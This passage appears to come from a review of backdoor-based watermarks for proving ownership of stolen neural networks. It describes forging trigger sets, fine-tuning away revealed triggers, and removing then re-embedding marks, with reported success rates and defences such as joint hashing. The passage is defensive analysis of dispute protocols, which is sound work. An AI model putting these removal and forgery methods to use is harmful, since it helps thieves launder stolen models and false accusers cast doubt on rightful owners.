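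The other problem arises when the owner reveals the triggers in a dispute. Xiao and colleagues note that the ideal way to remove a mark is to train the model to forget its triggers, which a thief normally can't do without having them. Once they are revealed, the thief could fine-tune the stolen model on those images with different labels and present the result as the unmarked original. Nobody seems to have tested this attack, but it requires only ordinary fine-tuning. To prevent this, the judge would have to collect both models before showing either side the other's triggers.

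A defendant may also gain from a forged claim without winning outright. Suppose an owner accuses a company of theft and shows 99 matches out of 100, and the company answers with 100 matches of its own. If the owner has to prove the theft and the verifier has no dates to compare, the resulting doubt may be enough for the company to avoid liability. Fan and colleagues describe forged marks as a way to cast doubt on ownership. Bao and colleagues' protocol seems especially vulnerable to this tactic, because the verifier asks both sides for evidence and keeps no register.

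Lee and colleagues also assume that the person making the false claim is a thief. The false accusers in Liu and colleagues' study had stolen nothing, so they had no mark to hide. Once they had trained a few helper models, they could make a trigger set in under 20 minutes.

Asking for an unmarked model wouldn't settle that case. The forged triggers fool most models trained for the same task, so neither side's ordinary models would pass as unmarked, and either side could train a model that would. Removal and re-embedding are useless to this accuser, who can't change the model the victim is running. Forging is the only attack in the table that works against a model someone else controls.

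### Removal followed by a false claim

A thief who wants to hide the theft and claim the model can combine the methods. Lee and colleagues tested this by retraining from queries to weaken the owner's mark, then either re-embedding a new mark or forging one. With Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10, the model matched 98 percent of the thief's triggers and 17 percent of the owner's after re-embedding, compared with 100 percent and 24 percent after forging. Across the 55 models, the thief led by at least 60 points in 21 cases with re-embedding and by at least 20 points in 23 cases with forging.

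The combination also weakens Lee and colleagues' own test. A thief who retrains the model before adding a new mark can keep the intermediate version, which has only a weak trace of the owner's mark and none of the thief's. If the judge accepts that version as unmarked, both the owner and the thief can produce the unmarked model the test requires.

Joint hashing stops the forged variant but not the re-embedded one. An early timestamp shows that the owner's triggers are older, but the thief's copy may no longer match them. If too few triggers still match, the owner needs another way to show that the copy came from the registered model, perhaps a fingerprint designed to survive retraining.
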